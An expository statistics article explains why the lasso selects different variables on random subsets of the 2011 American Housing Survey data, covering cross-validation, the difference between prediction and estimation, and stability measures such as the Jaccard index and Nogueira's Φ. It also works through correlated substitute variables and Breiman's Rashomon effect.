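# Why the lasso selects different variables on random subsets of the same housing data

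## The lasso, prediction and variable selection

The lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") is a form of linear regression for data with many candidate variables. It predicts an outcome, such as the price of a house, as a weighted sum of recorded characteristics, and it gives many of them a weight of exactly zero. The variables with nonzero weights are the ones it selects. Tibshirani proposed the method in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996) to predict more accurately than ordinary regression and to produce a model short enough to interpret. It is now a standard tool in genomics, finance and the social sciences (Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani, *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression*, 2025).

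A fitted lasso thus seems to show both what a house is worth and which of its characteristics matter. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, gave reason to doubt that it shows which characteristics matter. They fitted the lasso to ten random subsets of one US housing survey, and the selected variables varied from subset to subset while the accuracy of the predictions barely changed. Explaining this result requires knowing what the lasso minimises and what its users can and cannot check.

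### Linear regression and overfitting

A linear regression predicts the price of house i as

β₀ + β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … + βₚxᵢₚ

where the x's are the p recorded variables (floor area, bathrooms, age and so on) and the β's are the coefficients. The coefficient on bathrooms is the difference in predicted price between two houses that differ by one bathroom and agree on every other variable in the regression. Ordinary least squares, the usual way of finding the coefficients, takes the values that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible, an error being the gap between a house's actual and predicted price.

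The common measure of fit, R², sets that sum against the squared errors from guessing the average price for every house:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the regression) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

Guessing the average scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, or 100%.

R² overstates how well a regression predicts when it is computed on the same houses used to estimate the coefficients. Adding a variable can never lower this R², even if the variable is a column of random numbers. With 1,001 houses and 150 columns of noise, ordinary least squares reaches an R² of about 15% on average, and with 1,000 such columns it fits every price exactly. These fits don't help predict the prices of other houses. Statisticians call this problem overfitting. The standard protection is to set some houses aside before fitting, as a hold-out sample, and compute R² on those.

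Mullainathan and Spiess fitted several methods to 10,000 owner-occupied units from the 2011 American Housing Survey, using 150 variables to predict the logarithm of each home's value, and held out another 41,808 units. Ordinary least squares had an R² of 47.3% on the homes used for fitting and 41.7% on the held-out ones. A random forest, which averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, fell from 85.1% to 45.5%. The random forest was still the better predictor, but nobody could have told by how much from its R² on the homes used for fitting.

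A hold-out score reliably estimates a model's accuracy only on cases that resemble the held-out ones. In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) used a random forest to tell prostate-cancer patients from healthy men by their gene activity. The error rate was 2% when a random half of the 102 men were held out. It was 24% when Efron held out the men with the highest ID numbers, who had perhaps joined the study later. A price model that does well on randomly held-out homes from 2011 could fail in the same way on homes from 2015.

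### The lasso and its exact zeros

A list of 150 variables is modest, because an analyst who suspects that a fireplace is worth more in some kinds of house than in others will also want combinations of variables. In *Machine Learning*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, Hansen calculates that ten yes-or-no variables with all their combinations make 1,024 terms, and twenty make more than a million. Once there are more terms than houses, ordinary least squares has no unique solution, and its coefficients can become erratic well before that point.

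The lasso deals with this by adding a penalty to the sum of squared errors. It picks the coefficients that minimise

(1/2n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where n is the number of houses and yᵢ the price of house i. The first part is the sum of squared errors divided by 2n. The second is the sum of the absolute coefficients, leaving out β₀, times the penalty level λ. Analysts usually standardise the variables first, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Otherwise the penalty on floor area would depend on whether the survey recorded it in square feet or square metres. Some authors scale the formula differently (Hansen omits the 1/2n), so a value of λ from one text or program need not mean the same in another.

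The reason for the exact zeros is easiest to see when the variables are uncorrelated with one another. The formula then splits into a separate problem for each variable. Write cⱼ for the covariance of variable j with price. Apart from a constant, the lasso has to minimise

½βⱼ² − cⱼβⱼ + λ|βⱼ|

Suppose cⱼ is positive and βⱼ moves from zero to a very small positive value ε. The error term falls by about cⱼε and the penalty rises by λε. If cⱼ is smaller than λ, this move increases the total, as does any larger move or a move in the other direction, so the best coefficient is exactly zero. If cⱼ is larger than λ, the minimum is at cⱼ − λ. Negative covariances work the same way with the sign reversed. The lasso therefore moves each covariance towards zero by λ, stopping at zero if it gets there.

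This example uses three invented variables that are uncorrelated with one another. The variables and price are all standardised. The first column of figures gives each variable's covariance with price, which in this special case is also its least-squares coefficient.

| Variable | Covariance with price | Lasso, λ = 0.05 | Lasso, λ = 0.25 | Ridge, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
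| Age of house | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Lot size | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.04 |

The lasso keeps all three variables at the lower penalty level but only floor area at the higher one. Lot size drops out when λ reaches 0.08 and age drops out at 0.20. At 0.50, no variables remain.

The last column shows ridge regression, an older method that Hoerl and Kennard proposed in 1970. Its penalty, here (λ/2)·Σⱼβⱼ², uses the squares of the coefficients instead of their absolute values. This penalty is negligible for coefficients close to zero, so a variable with any covariance gets a nonzero coefficient. When the variables are uncorrelated, ridge divides every covariance by 1 + λ. The coefficients shrink in proportion and none reaches zero, so ridge regression doesn't select a set of variables to interpret.

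Real housing variables are correlated, so the lasso rule applies to a variable's covariance with the part of the price that the other variables leave unexplained. The coefficient on floor area therefore depends on what else is in the model.

When Tibshirani introduced the lasso in 1996, he warned that older procedures that keep or drop each variable outright "can be extremely variable", because small changes in the data can lead to very different models. He presented the lasso as combining the short lists of variables from these procedures with the stability of ridge regression. This claim has some merit for the sizes of the coefficients, but the set of selected variables can still change. Suppose λ is 0.08 and the covariance of lot size with price is 0.09 in one sample and 0.07 in the next. The coefficient falls from 0.01 to zero, which barely changes the predictions but removes lot size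 from the selected set. Tibshirani's own example, which used eight clinical measures on prostate-cancer patients, also suggests this problem. The lasso kept three of the eight measures. When Tibshirani refitted it to 200 artificial datasets resampled from the original, the middle 90% of the coefficients for one of the three, prostate weight, included zero.

### Choosing the penalty level

At λ = 0 the lasso is ordinary least squares, and at a high enough λ it predicts the average price for every house. Most users choose a value in between by cross-validation, which repeats the hold-out idea inside the data used for fitting. The analyst splits the houses at random into, say, five equal groups, or folds, and chooses candidate values of λ. For each value, the analyst fits the lasso to four folds, predicts the prices in the fifth and records the squared errors, repeating this until every fold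 has been left out once. The analyst then refits the lasso to all five folds using the λ with the smallest total error. Tibshirani tried 15 values with five folds, which meant 75 fits. Leaving out a single house at a time is also possible, but, as *Tuning parameter selection in econometrics* (2024) points out, it takes n fits for each λ. The analyst doesn't use the real hold-out sample in cross-validation, since its R² would otherwise not be a fair test.

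In the housing data the lasso had an R² of 46.0% on the homes used for fitting, a little below ordinary least squares, and 43.3% on the held-out homes, a little above. The gain is small, and the 95% intervals of the two hold-out figures overlap. There is theory behind the practice as well. Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov (2016), in *On Cross-Validated Lasso*, proved that, with normally distributed noise, the gap between the predictions of the cross-validated lasso and those of the true model shrinks at the rate

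√(s log p / n) × √log(pn)

where s is the number of variables whose true coefficients are not zero. Apart from the second factor, which grows very slowly, no method can do better.

Cross-validation, however, does not take account of which variables have nonzero coefficients. Two values of λ with the same prediction error tie, even if they select quite different variables. The winning λ also tends to be too low for variable selection, because raising λ both removes weak variables and shrinks the coefficients of strong ones. In the table above, raising λ from zero to 0.25 removes lot size but also halves the coefficient on floor area. R² on those data falls from 29.6% to 18.8%, and the halved coefficient alone accounts for more than half of the loss. A lower λ avoids most of that loss but lets in some irrelevant variables, with coefficients too small to harm the predictions much.

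In *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments*, Han, Mylona and colleagues (2026) simulated data in which only five of 80 candidate variables had an effect, so they could count how many unneeded variables the lasso kept. When the effects were fairly strong, the lasso with five-fold cross-validation kept between 17 and 20 variables on average. With 160 observations instead of 50, it missed practically none of the five but still kept about 12 of the 75 that had no effect. Stricter ways of choosing λ keep fewer variables, but Han and colleagues warn that these can also drop variables that matter.

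*Tuning Parameter Selection for Penalized Estimation via R^2* (2022) proposes a remedy that fits this diagnosis well. It replaces the squared error in the left-out folds with the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes. Shrinking all the predictions towards their average in the same proportion does not change this correlation, so the criterion no longer penalizes a high λ merely for shrinking them.

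### Prediction and estimation

Mullainathan and Spiess distinguish statistical problems by whether the goal is prediction or estimation. A tax assessor wants ŷ, the predicted price of a house, while an economist who asks how much more buyers pay for a second bathroom wants β̂, the estimated coefficient. The lasso produces both, but its penalty and tuning are designed for prediction, and Mullainathan and Spiess warn against reading its coefficients as if they came from a method designed for estimation.

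The difference matters because only the predictions can be checked directly, by comparing them with the prices of held-out houses. The data don't include the true coefficient on bathrooms, so to vouch for β̂, a researcher has to rely on assumptions about how the data arose or find outside evidence, such as an experiment. Han and colleagues could count mistakes in the selected set only because they had specified the true model themselves.

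Good predictions are only weak evidence that the coefficients are accurate, as a small example from Efron shows. The centre of a normal distribution with variance 1 is estimated from 25 draws, once by their mean and once by their median. The mean has an expected squared error of 0.04 and the median about 0.063, which is 57% worse. When each is used to predict a 26th draw, that draw's own variance of 1 is added to both errors. They become 1.04 and about 1.063, so the median is only 2% worse. Comparing the predictions therefore almost hides a large difference in the quality of the estimates. The same effect could easily occur with house prices. A hold-out R² of 43.3% means that more than half of the variation remains unexplained, so a sizeable mistake in a coefficient may add very little to the total prediction error.

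Chetverikov and colleagues also proved nearly optimal rates for the lasso's coefficient estimates. But their bound is useful only if the number of variables that matter is small relative to the sample, which the analyst has to assume. The bound also covers only the overall distance between the estimated and true coefficients, which can be tiny even when the lasso selects the wrong variables. If the true coefficient on lot size is 0.01 and the lasso sets it to zero, the estimate is off by only 0.01, but the selected set is missing a variable that belongs in it.

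## The experiment on American housing data

Mullainathan and Spiess used data from the 2011 American Housing Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts for the Department of Housing and Urban Development. According to the bureau's *American Housing Survey for the United States*, it is the most comprehensive national housing survey in the country and covers housing quality, costs, equipment, fuel and recent moves. From the 2011 sample of 186,448 units, Mullainathan and Spiess kept the 51,808 owner-occupied homes in the metropolitan part that had a recorded value above zero. They predicted the logarithm of that value, so a prediction of $100,000 for a $200,000 home counts as the same error as a prediction of $500,000 for a $1 million home.

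The 150 variables include all the available measures of the home and its quality, such as floor area, number of rooms and year of construction. They record location only by city or suburban status and by four census regions, so Seattle and Phoenix fall into the same region. That may be one reason no method explained even half of the variation among the held-out homes. Twelve further variables record missing answers. A missing answer may help predict a home's value, so these variables can be selected even though they don't describe the home.

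### How well each method predicted

The table gives the hold-out scores of ordinary least squares, the lasso, the random forest, a single regression tree and an ensemble. The regression tree sorts homes by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the ensemble is a weighted combination of the tree, the lasso and the forest. The last two columns give the mean squared error in log value for the cheapest fifth of the held-out homes and for the middle fifth.

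| Method | Hold-out R² | 95% interval | Error, cheapest fifth | Error, middle fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 41.7% | 39.7–43.7% | 2.180 | 0.203 |
| Regression tree | 34.5% | 32.6–36.5% | 2.431 | 0.190 |
| Lasso | 43.3% | 41.5–45.2% | 2.151 | 0.177 |
| Random forest | 45.5% | 43.6–47.5% | 2.105 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble | 45.9% | 44.0–47.9% | 2.081 | 0.167 |

The lasso's errors were 10 to 13% smaller than those of ordinary least squares in the three middle fifths. They were only 1.3% smaller in the cheapest fifth and 1.9% larger in the most expensive one.

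About two thirds of the lasso's total squared error comes from the cheapest fifth of homes. A mean squared error of 0.177 means that predictions are typically off by a factor of about 1.5, while 2.151 means a factor of more than four. The sample includes any home with a recorded value above zero, and on a logarithmic scale very low values lie far from the rest. As a result, the lasso's 13% advantage in the middle fifth adds less than half a percentage point to its R², and two models could differ quite a lot on mid-priced homes and still have almost the same R².

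The intervals in the table also allow only for chance in which homes landed in the hold-out sample. They treat each fitted model as fixed, so they don't show how much the lasso would have changed if it had been fitted to a different 10,000 homes. As Mullainathan and Spiess explain in their online appendix, that kind of variation is very hard to estimate for many machine-learning methods. Theoretical results are scarce, and the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating such variation by resampling the data, often fails for methods with cross-validated tuning. A more direct approach, used in the experiment with subsets, is to fit the lasso repeatedly to different homes and see which variables it selects.

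### Ten subsets and one penalty level

Mullainathan and Spiess chose λ before they made the subsets. They drew a random tenth of the 51,808 homes, fitted the lasso to it at various values of λ, and estimated how well each fit predicted the remaining homes (about 46,600). They kept the λ with the smallest error. Then they split the whole sample at random into ten non-overlapping subsets of about 5,180 homes each, fitted the lasso to each subset with this λ, and plotted which coefficients were not zero.

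Choosing λ on a tenth of the data was sensible because the right penalty level depends on the sample size. Even an irrelevant variable has some covariance with log value by chance. If both are standardised, this covariance is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.014 with 5,180 homes and 0.004 with 51,808. With a λ just high enough to exclude irrelevant variables in the full sample, the lasso would select many of them in the subsets.

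Because λ was the same in every subset, the selected variables can differ only because the homes differ. If λ had been tuned again in each subset, cross-validation might have picked a higher value in one subset than in another, and some variables would have dropped out for that reason alone. The appendix mentions that tuning λ again in each subset could give similar results, but includes no figures for this.

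The published chart has one column for each subset and one row for each coefficient. A cell is black if the coefficient is nonzero in that subset and white if it is zero, which is why the appendix calls it a "barcode graph". A stable selected set would appear as unbroken black lines running across the chart. Here is an invented miniature with six variables and four subsets:

| Variable | Subset 1 | Subset 2 | Subset 3 | Subset 4 | Selection frequency |
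|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | 1.00 |
| Bathrooms | ■ | □ | ■ | □ | 0.50 |
| Bedrooms | □ | ■ | □ | ■ | 0.50 |
| Age of house | ■ | ■ | ■ | □ | 0.75 |
| Lot size | □ | □ | □ | □ | 0.00 |
| Porch | □ | □ | □ | ■ | 0.25 |

The last column gives each variable's selection frequency, the share of fits in which the lasso selects it. In the miniature, the lasso selects floor area in every fit and most of the other variables in only some.

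The real chart has few unbroken lines, because a variable that the lasso used in one subset could be missing from the next. In each subset, the lasso left more than half of the variables unused. Mullainathan and Spiess found "few stable patterns overall", while R² stayed "roughly constant" across subsets. They attribute the changing selection to correlated variables, such as floor area and the number of rooms, which can replace one another in a prediction. They also take it as a sign that these data do not meet the irrepresentable condition, a limit on such correlations that must hold for the lasso to find the true variables.

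No home belongs to two subsets, so the ten fits are about as close to ten separate surveys as a single dataset allows. Changes in the housing market or in the wording of questions cannot explain why the selected sets differ, because all the homes come from the same year and the same questionnaire and were assigned to subsets at random. An analyst who had surveyed only the 5,180 homes in one subset would have had no warning that another 5,180 would lead to a different set of variables.

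However, the chart shows the instability only for subsets of about 5,180 homes, a tenth of the full sample. With all 51,808, the chance covariances would be about a third as large, and the selected set might well be steadier. The experiment can't test this, because that would take ten samples of 51,808 homes each.

### What the published results leave open

Mullainathan and Spiess report that R² was roughly constant across the ten subsets, which is half of their finding, but they give no R² for any subset in the article or its appendix. They also don't specify whether they computed it on the homes in each subset or on homes outside it. The missing details matter because R² is noisy. The lasso's interval in the table above extends nearly two percentage points either way, with 41,808 homes. With 5,180 homes, the interval would be almost three times as wide, or about five points either way.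 Ten such scores could easily spread over several points by chance, and "roughly constant" might still be a fair description of them.

Equal accuracy is also a weaker result than equal predictions. Two lassos can both have an R² of 43% and disagree about many individual homes, particularly in the middle of the market, where errors add little to the total. The article doesn't compare the ten models' predictions for the same homes, a comparison that would show how interchangeable the models are.

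The only number the paper gives for the selected sets is that "more than half" of the variables are unused. It reports no selection frequencies or index of agreement, so readers have to judge the instability from the chart's pattern of black and white cells. The pattern is striking, but several features of the chart make it hard to interpret.

The chart's cells don't show the size of a coefficient. A coefficient of 0.001 gets the same black cell as one of 0.5, so the chart can't show whether the changes mostly involve coefficients close to zero or include large ones too. If they mostly involve coefficients close to zero, the lasso keeps finding the same few strong variables even though the chart looks chaotic. If large coefficients vanish as well, the problem for interpretation is much worse.

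Each row of the chart represents one parameter of the regression, and a single characteristic of a home can have several parameters. A variable with several categories, such as census region, enters the regression as a group of yes-or-no variables, each with its own coefficient. If the lasso drops one of these and keeps the others, the chart shows a change even though the lasso still uses region to predict the home's value.

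The choice of variables matters more. Mullainathan and Spiess typically include redundant variables on purpose, because these can improve the lasso's predictions. For example, they include census regions alongside states. The regions would add nothing in ordinary least squares, because the state determines the region. But if homes are worth more throughout the West, the lasso can capture the difference with one penalized coefficient for the region instead of one for each western state. The housing data do not include states, but they include two overlapping measures of city and suburban status.

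This is good practice for prediction but bad for interpreting the selected variables. An analyst interested in interpretation would probably remove near-duplicates first, and might then get a more stable set than the one in the chart. The chart is strong evidence against interpreting the variables a lasso selects from a list built for prediction, but weaker evidence about a short, carefully chosen list.

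The exercise also uses only one penalty level, the one with the smallest prediction error. The appendix mentions a common alternative, the one-standard-error rule, which takes the simplest model whose estimated error is within one standard error of the minimum. The higher penalty would normally leave fewer variables, perhaps only those with the strongest and most consistent relation to house value. The chart cannot show whether the selected sets would then have been more similar.

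### Replication files and a later rerun

Researchers who want the missing numbers can start from the files that Mullainathan and Spiess deposited as *Replication data for: Machine Learning* (2017) with the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research, a data archive in Michigan. The archive distributes the files as received, without checking them.

The online tutorial *Introduction to Machine Learning* reruns a version of the exercise with published code. It uses 43 variables from the same housing data and adds 20 columns of random numbers, which a good selection method should leave out. At the λ with the smallest cross-validation error on the full data, the lasso kept 49 of the 63 columns. Only 43 columns describe homes, so at least six of those it kept are random numbers. These are errors whatever the true model is, because random numbers do not affect house values, and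 they suggest that the lasso also keeps too many of the real variables.

The tutorial then fits the lasso to ten subsets and charts the nonzero coefficients, which again differ a good deal from subset to subset. The shorter list has fewer than a third of the original 150 variables, so the full list isn't needed to produce this result. But it still contains both measures of city and suburban status, and many of its other variables are related (the correlation between bedrooms and bathrooms is 0.54).

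The tutorial's text describes the chart as the effect of removing one tenth of the data, but the code fits the lasso to each tenth alone, which is a much harsher test. Two samples that each leave out a different tenth share eight ninths of their homes, whereas the ten subsets share none. The code also takes its λ from the full data. That λ is probably too low for samples a tenth of the size, so some of the changes in the chart may come from noise columns entering and leaving the model. According to a comment in the code, the same thing happens at any intermediate λ. The tutorial prints no counts or R² by subset, so it supports the original finding but doesn't quantify it.

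### Measuring the agreement between selected sets

A simple way to put a number on the agreement between two selected sets, A and B, is the Jaccard index. It divides the number of variables in both sets by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. With more than two sets, the analyst averages the index over all pairs, so ten subsets require 45 comparisons. In the small example above, the lasso selects four variables across subsets 1 and 2, and two of them, floor area and age, are selected on both, so the index for that pair is 0.5. The average over all six pairs is 0.48.

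Some overlap would occur even if the variables were chosen at random. Repeatedly drawing three variables at random from six would give an average index of 0.37.

The same thing happens with a list as long as the one in the housing data. Suppose two fits each select 60 of 150 variables at random. Each variable in one set has a 60/150, or 40%, chance of being in the other, so the sets share 24 variables on average. Together they contain 60 + 60 − 24 = 96 different variables, and the Jaccard index is 24/96 = 0.25. Random pairs nearly always share between 18 and 30 variables, so finding 25 variables in both lists doesn't confirm them, because two random lists would share about as many.

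Chance agreement also rises with the number of variables the method selects. The index is about 0.11 for random sets of 30 variables out of 150 and about 0.67 for random sets of 120. Lowering λ so that the lasso keeps nearly all the variables would therefore raise the index without making the selection more informative.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, looked for a measure without this defect. They identified at least 15 existing measures and repeated a warning that having so many may tempt researchers to report whichever makes their method look most stable. They then required that a measure work when the sets differ in size, fall as each variable is selected less consistently, stay within fixed bounds, reach its maximum only when all the sets are identical, and have the same expected value for random sets of any size. None of the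 15 measures met all five requirements, though the Jaccard index failed only the last.

Their own measure works with selection frequencies. Suppose an analyst fits the lasso M times to data with p variables, and let fⱼ be the selection frequency of variable j. The variance of its selection from fit to fit is

sⱼ² = M/(M − 1) · fⱼ(1 − fⱼ)

which is zero for a variable that the lasso selects always or never, and largest for one that it selects half the time. If k̄ is the average number of variables in a selected set, the measure is

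Φ = 1 − [(1/p) · Σⱼ sⱼ²] / [(k̄/p)(1 − k̄/p)]

The numerator is the average variance across the variables. The denominator is the average variance expected if each fit had selected its actual number of variables at random. If every fit selects the same variables, the numerator is zero and Φ is 1. If the fits select variables at random, the numerator and denominator are about equal, so Φ is close to 0. The lowest possible value of Φ is −1/(M − 1), which is −0.11 for ten fits.

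In the miniature example, the six variances are 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.25, 0 and 0.25, with an average of 0.194. Each fit selects three of the six variables, so the denominator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This gives Φ = 1 − 0.194/0.25 = 0.22, which means that most of the agreement suggested by the Jaccard index of 0.48 was due to chance.

The formula becomes easier to interpret when every selected set has the same size k. If r is the average number of variables that two sets share, it simplifies to

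Φ = (r − k²/p) / (k − k²/p)

Here k²/p is the overlap expected by chance and k is the largest possible overlap, so Φ is the share of the possible overlap beyond chance that the method achieves. The next table applies this to sets of 60 out of 150 variables.

| Variables shared, out of 60 | Jaccard index | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 36 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 42 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 52 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
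| 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nogueira and colleagues suggest treating values below 0.40 as poor agreement and values above 0.75 as excellent. By this standard, two lists that share 36 of their 60 variables agree poorly, although most of each list appears in the other. The cut-offs are conventions borrowed from studies of how well several raters agree. They make sense here because Φ is mathematically the same as Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among, say, doctors who each sort the same patients into two groups. Each lasso fit corresponds to a doctor, and each variable corresponds to a patient, sorted as selected or not selected.

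This connection also provides confidence intervals for Φ and a test of whether one selection method is more stable than another. The theory treats the selected sets as independent draws, which suits the ten housing subsets quite well because they have no homes in common. However, ten fits are few for a result that becomes exact only as the number of fits grows. *How to Measure the Stability of Feature Selection*, a guide by Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, gives the calculation in a few lines of code. The code needs only a table of ones and zeros with a row for each fit and a column for each variable, which is the barcode graph with its rows and columns swapped. Anyone who regenerates the ten selected sets could therefore replace "few stable patterns" with an estimate of Φ and a confidence interval.

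Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, applied the measure to the lasso in simulated data. They generated 50 observations of 500 variables, only two of which affected the outcome, and fitted the lasso to 500 random halves of the data at each of many penalty levels. Φ was in the poor range at the λ with the smallest cross-validation error, and poor to intermediate at the higher λ from the one-standard-error rule. This fits the suspicion that a penalty level tuned for prediction is a bad choice for stable selection. It would be a mistake to apply these values to the housing data, though, because each housing subset has about 35 homes for every variable, while the simulation had ten variables for every observation.

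Even an exact Φ for the housing subsets would ignore how similar the variables are to one another. If one fit selects bedrooms and another selects bathrooms instead, Φ falls by as much as if the second had selected a column of random numbers. For prediction, though, the swap may hardly matter, since both variables record much the same thing about the size of a home. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) examines how to measure stability when variables are related.

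## Substitutes: how different variables give the same predictions

Mullainathan and Spiess compare the lasso's choice between correlated variables to "the flip of a coin". Such variables are substitutes because once one is in the model, adding the other barely improves the predictions. How often the choice changes between subsets depends on how closely the variables are correlated, how strongly they are related to price, the penalty level and the sample size. We can calculate this exactly for two variables.

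### When the lasso drops one of two variables

Let x₁ and x₂ be standardised variables with a positive correlation ρ, and let c₁ and c₂ be their covariances with the outcome. Both covariances are positive and c₁ is the larger. Apart from a constant, the lasso minimises

½(β₁² + 2ρβ₁β₂ + β₂²) − c₁β₁ − c₂β₂ + λ(|β₁| + |β₂|)

When two variables are uncorrelated, the term 2ρβ₁β₂ is zero and the lasso can treat each variable separately. When they are positively correlated, giving both a positive coefficient makes this term positive, which increases the quantity the lasso minimizes, because the variables partly repeat the same information.

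Suppose that only x₁ is in the model. Its coefficient is c₁ − λ, as in the uncorrelated case. Now move β₂ from zero to a very small positive value ε. The error term falls by about (c₂ − ρ(c₁ − λ))ε, which is smaller than c₂ε because x₁ already does part of the work of x₂. The penalty rises by λε. The move is not worth making if c₂ − ρ(c₁ − λ) is at most λ, so the lasso drops x₂ when

c₂ − λ ≤ ρ(c₁ − λ)

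(A negative β₂ would help only if c₂ were below ρc₁ − (1 + ρ)λ, which close substitutes of similar strength don't come near.)

The difference c − λ is the part of a variable's covariance that exceeds the penalty. At ρ = 0 the weaker variable stays in the model as long as this excess is positive. At ρ = 0.95 its excess has to be more than 95% of the stronger variable's. If it is, both variables stay, and the coefficient on x₂ is

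β₂ = [(c₂ − λ) − ρ(c₁ − λ)] / (1 − ρ²)

with the same formula for β₁ after swapping c₁ and c₂.

### An example with 5,000 homes

In this example, there are 5,000 homes, the outcome has variance 1, the two variables have a correlation of 0.95, and λ is 0.05. Both variables have a true covariance of 0.10 with the outcome, so they matter equally, but their covariances in any one sample will differ a little from 0.10. The table gives the coefficients for four possible samples.

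| Sample covariances | Lasso coefficients | Least-squares coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.102 and 0.098 | 0.052 and 0 | 0.091 and 0.011 |
| 0.101 and 0.099 | 0.046 and 0.006 | 0.071 and 0.031 |
| 0.100 and 0.100 | 0.026 and 0.026 | 0.051 and 0.051 |
| 0.098 and 0.102 | 0 and 0.052 | 0.011 and 0.091 |

In the first sample the excess of x₂ is 0.048, which is less than 95% of the excess of x₁, 0.052, so the lasso drops x₂. In the last sample it drops x₁ instead. Two analysts, each with one of these samples, would report opposite conclusions about which variable matters.

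The predictions are equally good in both cases. For new homes, a coefficient of 0.052 on either variable alone lowers the expected squared error by

2 × 0.052 × 0.10 − 0.052² ≈ 0.0077

The lasso that splits the weight evenly also achieves 0.0077. The best possible linear prediction would achieve 0.0103, but most of the difference comes from shrinkage. A single variable with an unshrunk coefficient of 0.10 would achieve 0.0100, so the second variable adds only 0.0003.

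The two one-variable models also give similar predictions for individual homes, which equal accuracy alone would not guarantee. Their predictions typically differ by 0.016 standard deviations of the outcome. The difference is larger for homes where x₁ and x₂ are far apart, but such homes are rare at a correlation of 0.95.

Sampling error easily produces the gap between 0.102 and 0.098. The standard error of the difference between the two covariances is √(2(1 − ρ)/n), or about 0.0045, and the gap is 0.004. To find how often the lasso drops x₂, rewrite the condition as

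c₂ − ρc₁ ≤ λ(1 − ρ)

The right-hand side is 0.0025. Across samples, the left-hand side averages 0.005, with a standard error of √((1 − ρ²)/n), about 0.0044. The right-hand side is therefore only 0.57 standard errors below that average. By a normal approximation, the lasso drops x₂ in about 28.6% of samples and x₁ in another 28.6%, so it keeps only one of the pair in roughly 57%. It selects different sets in two independent samples about 65% of the time.

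### What least squares reports about the same pair

Ordinary least squares estimates a coefficient for each variable instead of selecting between them. Across samples the coefficients average 0.051 each, with a standard error near 0.045. In the first sample the coefficient for x₂ is 0.011, with a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.10, which includes both zero and the true value of 0.051. The lasso's zero for x₂ has no interval, so the lasso output doesn't show this uncertainty. Mullainathan and Spiess make the same comparison, noting that in traditional estimation correlated variables lead to large standard errors, which indicate that the data cannot separate the variables' effects.

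In the first sample, the least squares interval for x₁ runs from 0.003 to 0.18, so an analyst who looks only at statistical significance would also keep x₁ and discard x₂. The sum of the two coefficients is a better guide. It is 0.103 with a standard error of 0.014, which is strong evidence that the pair matters, but the sample gives little information about how much each variable contributes.

The lasso's coefficient of 0.052 on x₁ is close to the true value of 0.051 only by coincidence, because two errors nearly cancel. Without x₂ in the model, x₁ picks up most of its effect, which raises the coefficient on x₁ to about 0.10. The penalty then lowers it by 0.05. Mullainathan and Spiess call the first error "a cousin of omitted variable bias".

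### Which variables flip

The same calculation works for any pair with equal true covariances c. The chance that only one survives is approximately 2Φ(−z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

z = (c − λ) × √(n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))

Flipping is frequent when z is small, which happens when the covariances barely exceed the penalty or when the correlation is close to one. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time, with λ kept at 0.05.

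| Change to the example | z | Only one survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 57% |
| True covariances of 0.08 | 0.34 | 73% |
| True covariances of 0.20 | 1.70 | 9% |
| Correlation of 0.50 | 2.04 | 4% |
| Correlation of 0.99 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 20,000 homes | 1.13 | 26% |
| 50,000 homes | 1.79 | 7% |

Strong variables with a moderate correlation hardly ever flip. Larger samples reduce flipping because the standard error shrinks while the distance between the average and the cutoff stays the same. An analyst with more data would normally also lower λ, which increases z further. For a pair like this one, moving from a tenth of the housing data to all of it would remove most of the instability. The exception is a pair exactly on the boundary, where c₂ − λ equals ρ(c₁ − λ) in the population. The lasso keeps the weaker variable of such a pair in about half of all samples, however large they are.

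The lasso can also select a weak variable on some subsets and drop it on others without any substitute, if the variable's covariance is close to λ, as in the earlier example of lot size. Readers can't distinguish this from substitution in the published chart of the housing subsets, because a white cell looks the same in either case. Mullainathan and Spiess are probably right that substitutes cause much of the instability, since the data contain so many related variables, but their chart doesn't show how much.

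### Many variables and many good models

With more than two variables, the lasso leaves out variable j when

|cⱼ − Σₖ rⱼₖβₖ| ≤ λ

where rⱼₖ is the correlation between variables j and k, and the sum covers the variables in the model. A variable therefore doesn't need a single close twin to become dispensable. The number of rooms may have only a moderate correlation with bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area separately, and the three together may still predict it well enough to push it out. A list of 150 variables has 11,175 pairs and vastly more of these larger combinations.

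Long before the housing experiment, the statistician Leo Breiman described the general problem in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. In his example, an analyst wants the best linear regression with five variables out of 30. There are about 140,000 candidates, and usually many have a sum of squared errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gave three possible equations of this kind. The first and third share one variable, with coefficients of −0.6 and −13.2, and the second shares none with either.

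When many models have nearly the same error, selection is unstable, because a slight change in the data can change which model has the lowest error. Breiman saw instability in other methods too. Removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he fitted a small neural network 100 times to the same data from different random starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

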